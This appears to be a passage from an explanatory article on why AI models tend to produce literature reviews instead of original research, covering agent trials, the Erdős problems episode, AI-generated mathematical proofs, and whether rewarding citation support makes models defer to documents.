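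*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the follow-up a month later, tested six models on Epoch's real work tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 whole studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas.

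### Erdős problems and new proofs

People can also mistake a literature search for original work. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The problems were listed as open on Bloom's site only because he didn't know of papers that solved them, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post. The announcement was wrong, but the search was useful, since the solutions were hard to find and Bloom could now update his list.

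A year later, models were proving results that no paper contained. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Linford reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of its run. Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) describes another AI proof, on the Yang-Mills theory of particle physics, whose written version is 1,147 pages long.

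These proofs show that the strongest models can do original work, so when a model writes a review instead, the cause isn't necessarily a basic limit on what models can do. But software can check every step of a formal proof, which lets a developer reward a correct new argument without asking for a source. Most research can't be checked this way. No program can confirm the hypothesis about the iron tablets, for example. Someone would have to reanalyze the third trial or run a new one, which takes much more work than checking citations.

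### Whether deference is the cause

None of these studies compares the same model before and after training to defer to documents, so the link between deference and unwanted literature reviews is an inference. They also mostly measured how original the models' ideas were, not how often a model returned a review when asked for ideas, so they don't show how common Kucharski's experience is.

The closest thing to a test of citation demands is a side experiment by Wang and colleagues, who asked some models to name their sources while writing an idea and others to name them afterward. Ideas written while naming sources were about 10% more alike. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only five topics, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It also changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what training would do.

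Several other things could explain a case like Kucharski's. A system that can't open data files can do little except summarize. A product designed to write reports may write one whatever the request. A model that keeps searching after it has enough material, as some do, may end up with more to summarize and less time for analysis. Deference could add to any of these, but Epoch found reuse even without internet access, so a lack of originality doesn't require deference.

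To separate these causes, a developer could save copies of a model before and after rewarding it for citation support, then give both the same requests for new analyses, with the data files in the input and a tool for running code. If only the later copy replied with summaries, missing data or tools could not be the reason. The developer could then repeat the training, leaving the model's labeled inferences out of the support score, to test whether the problem came from how the reward treats unsourced claims or from the habit of following documents.
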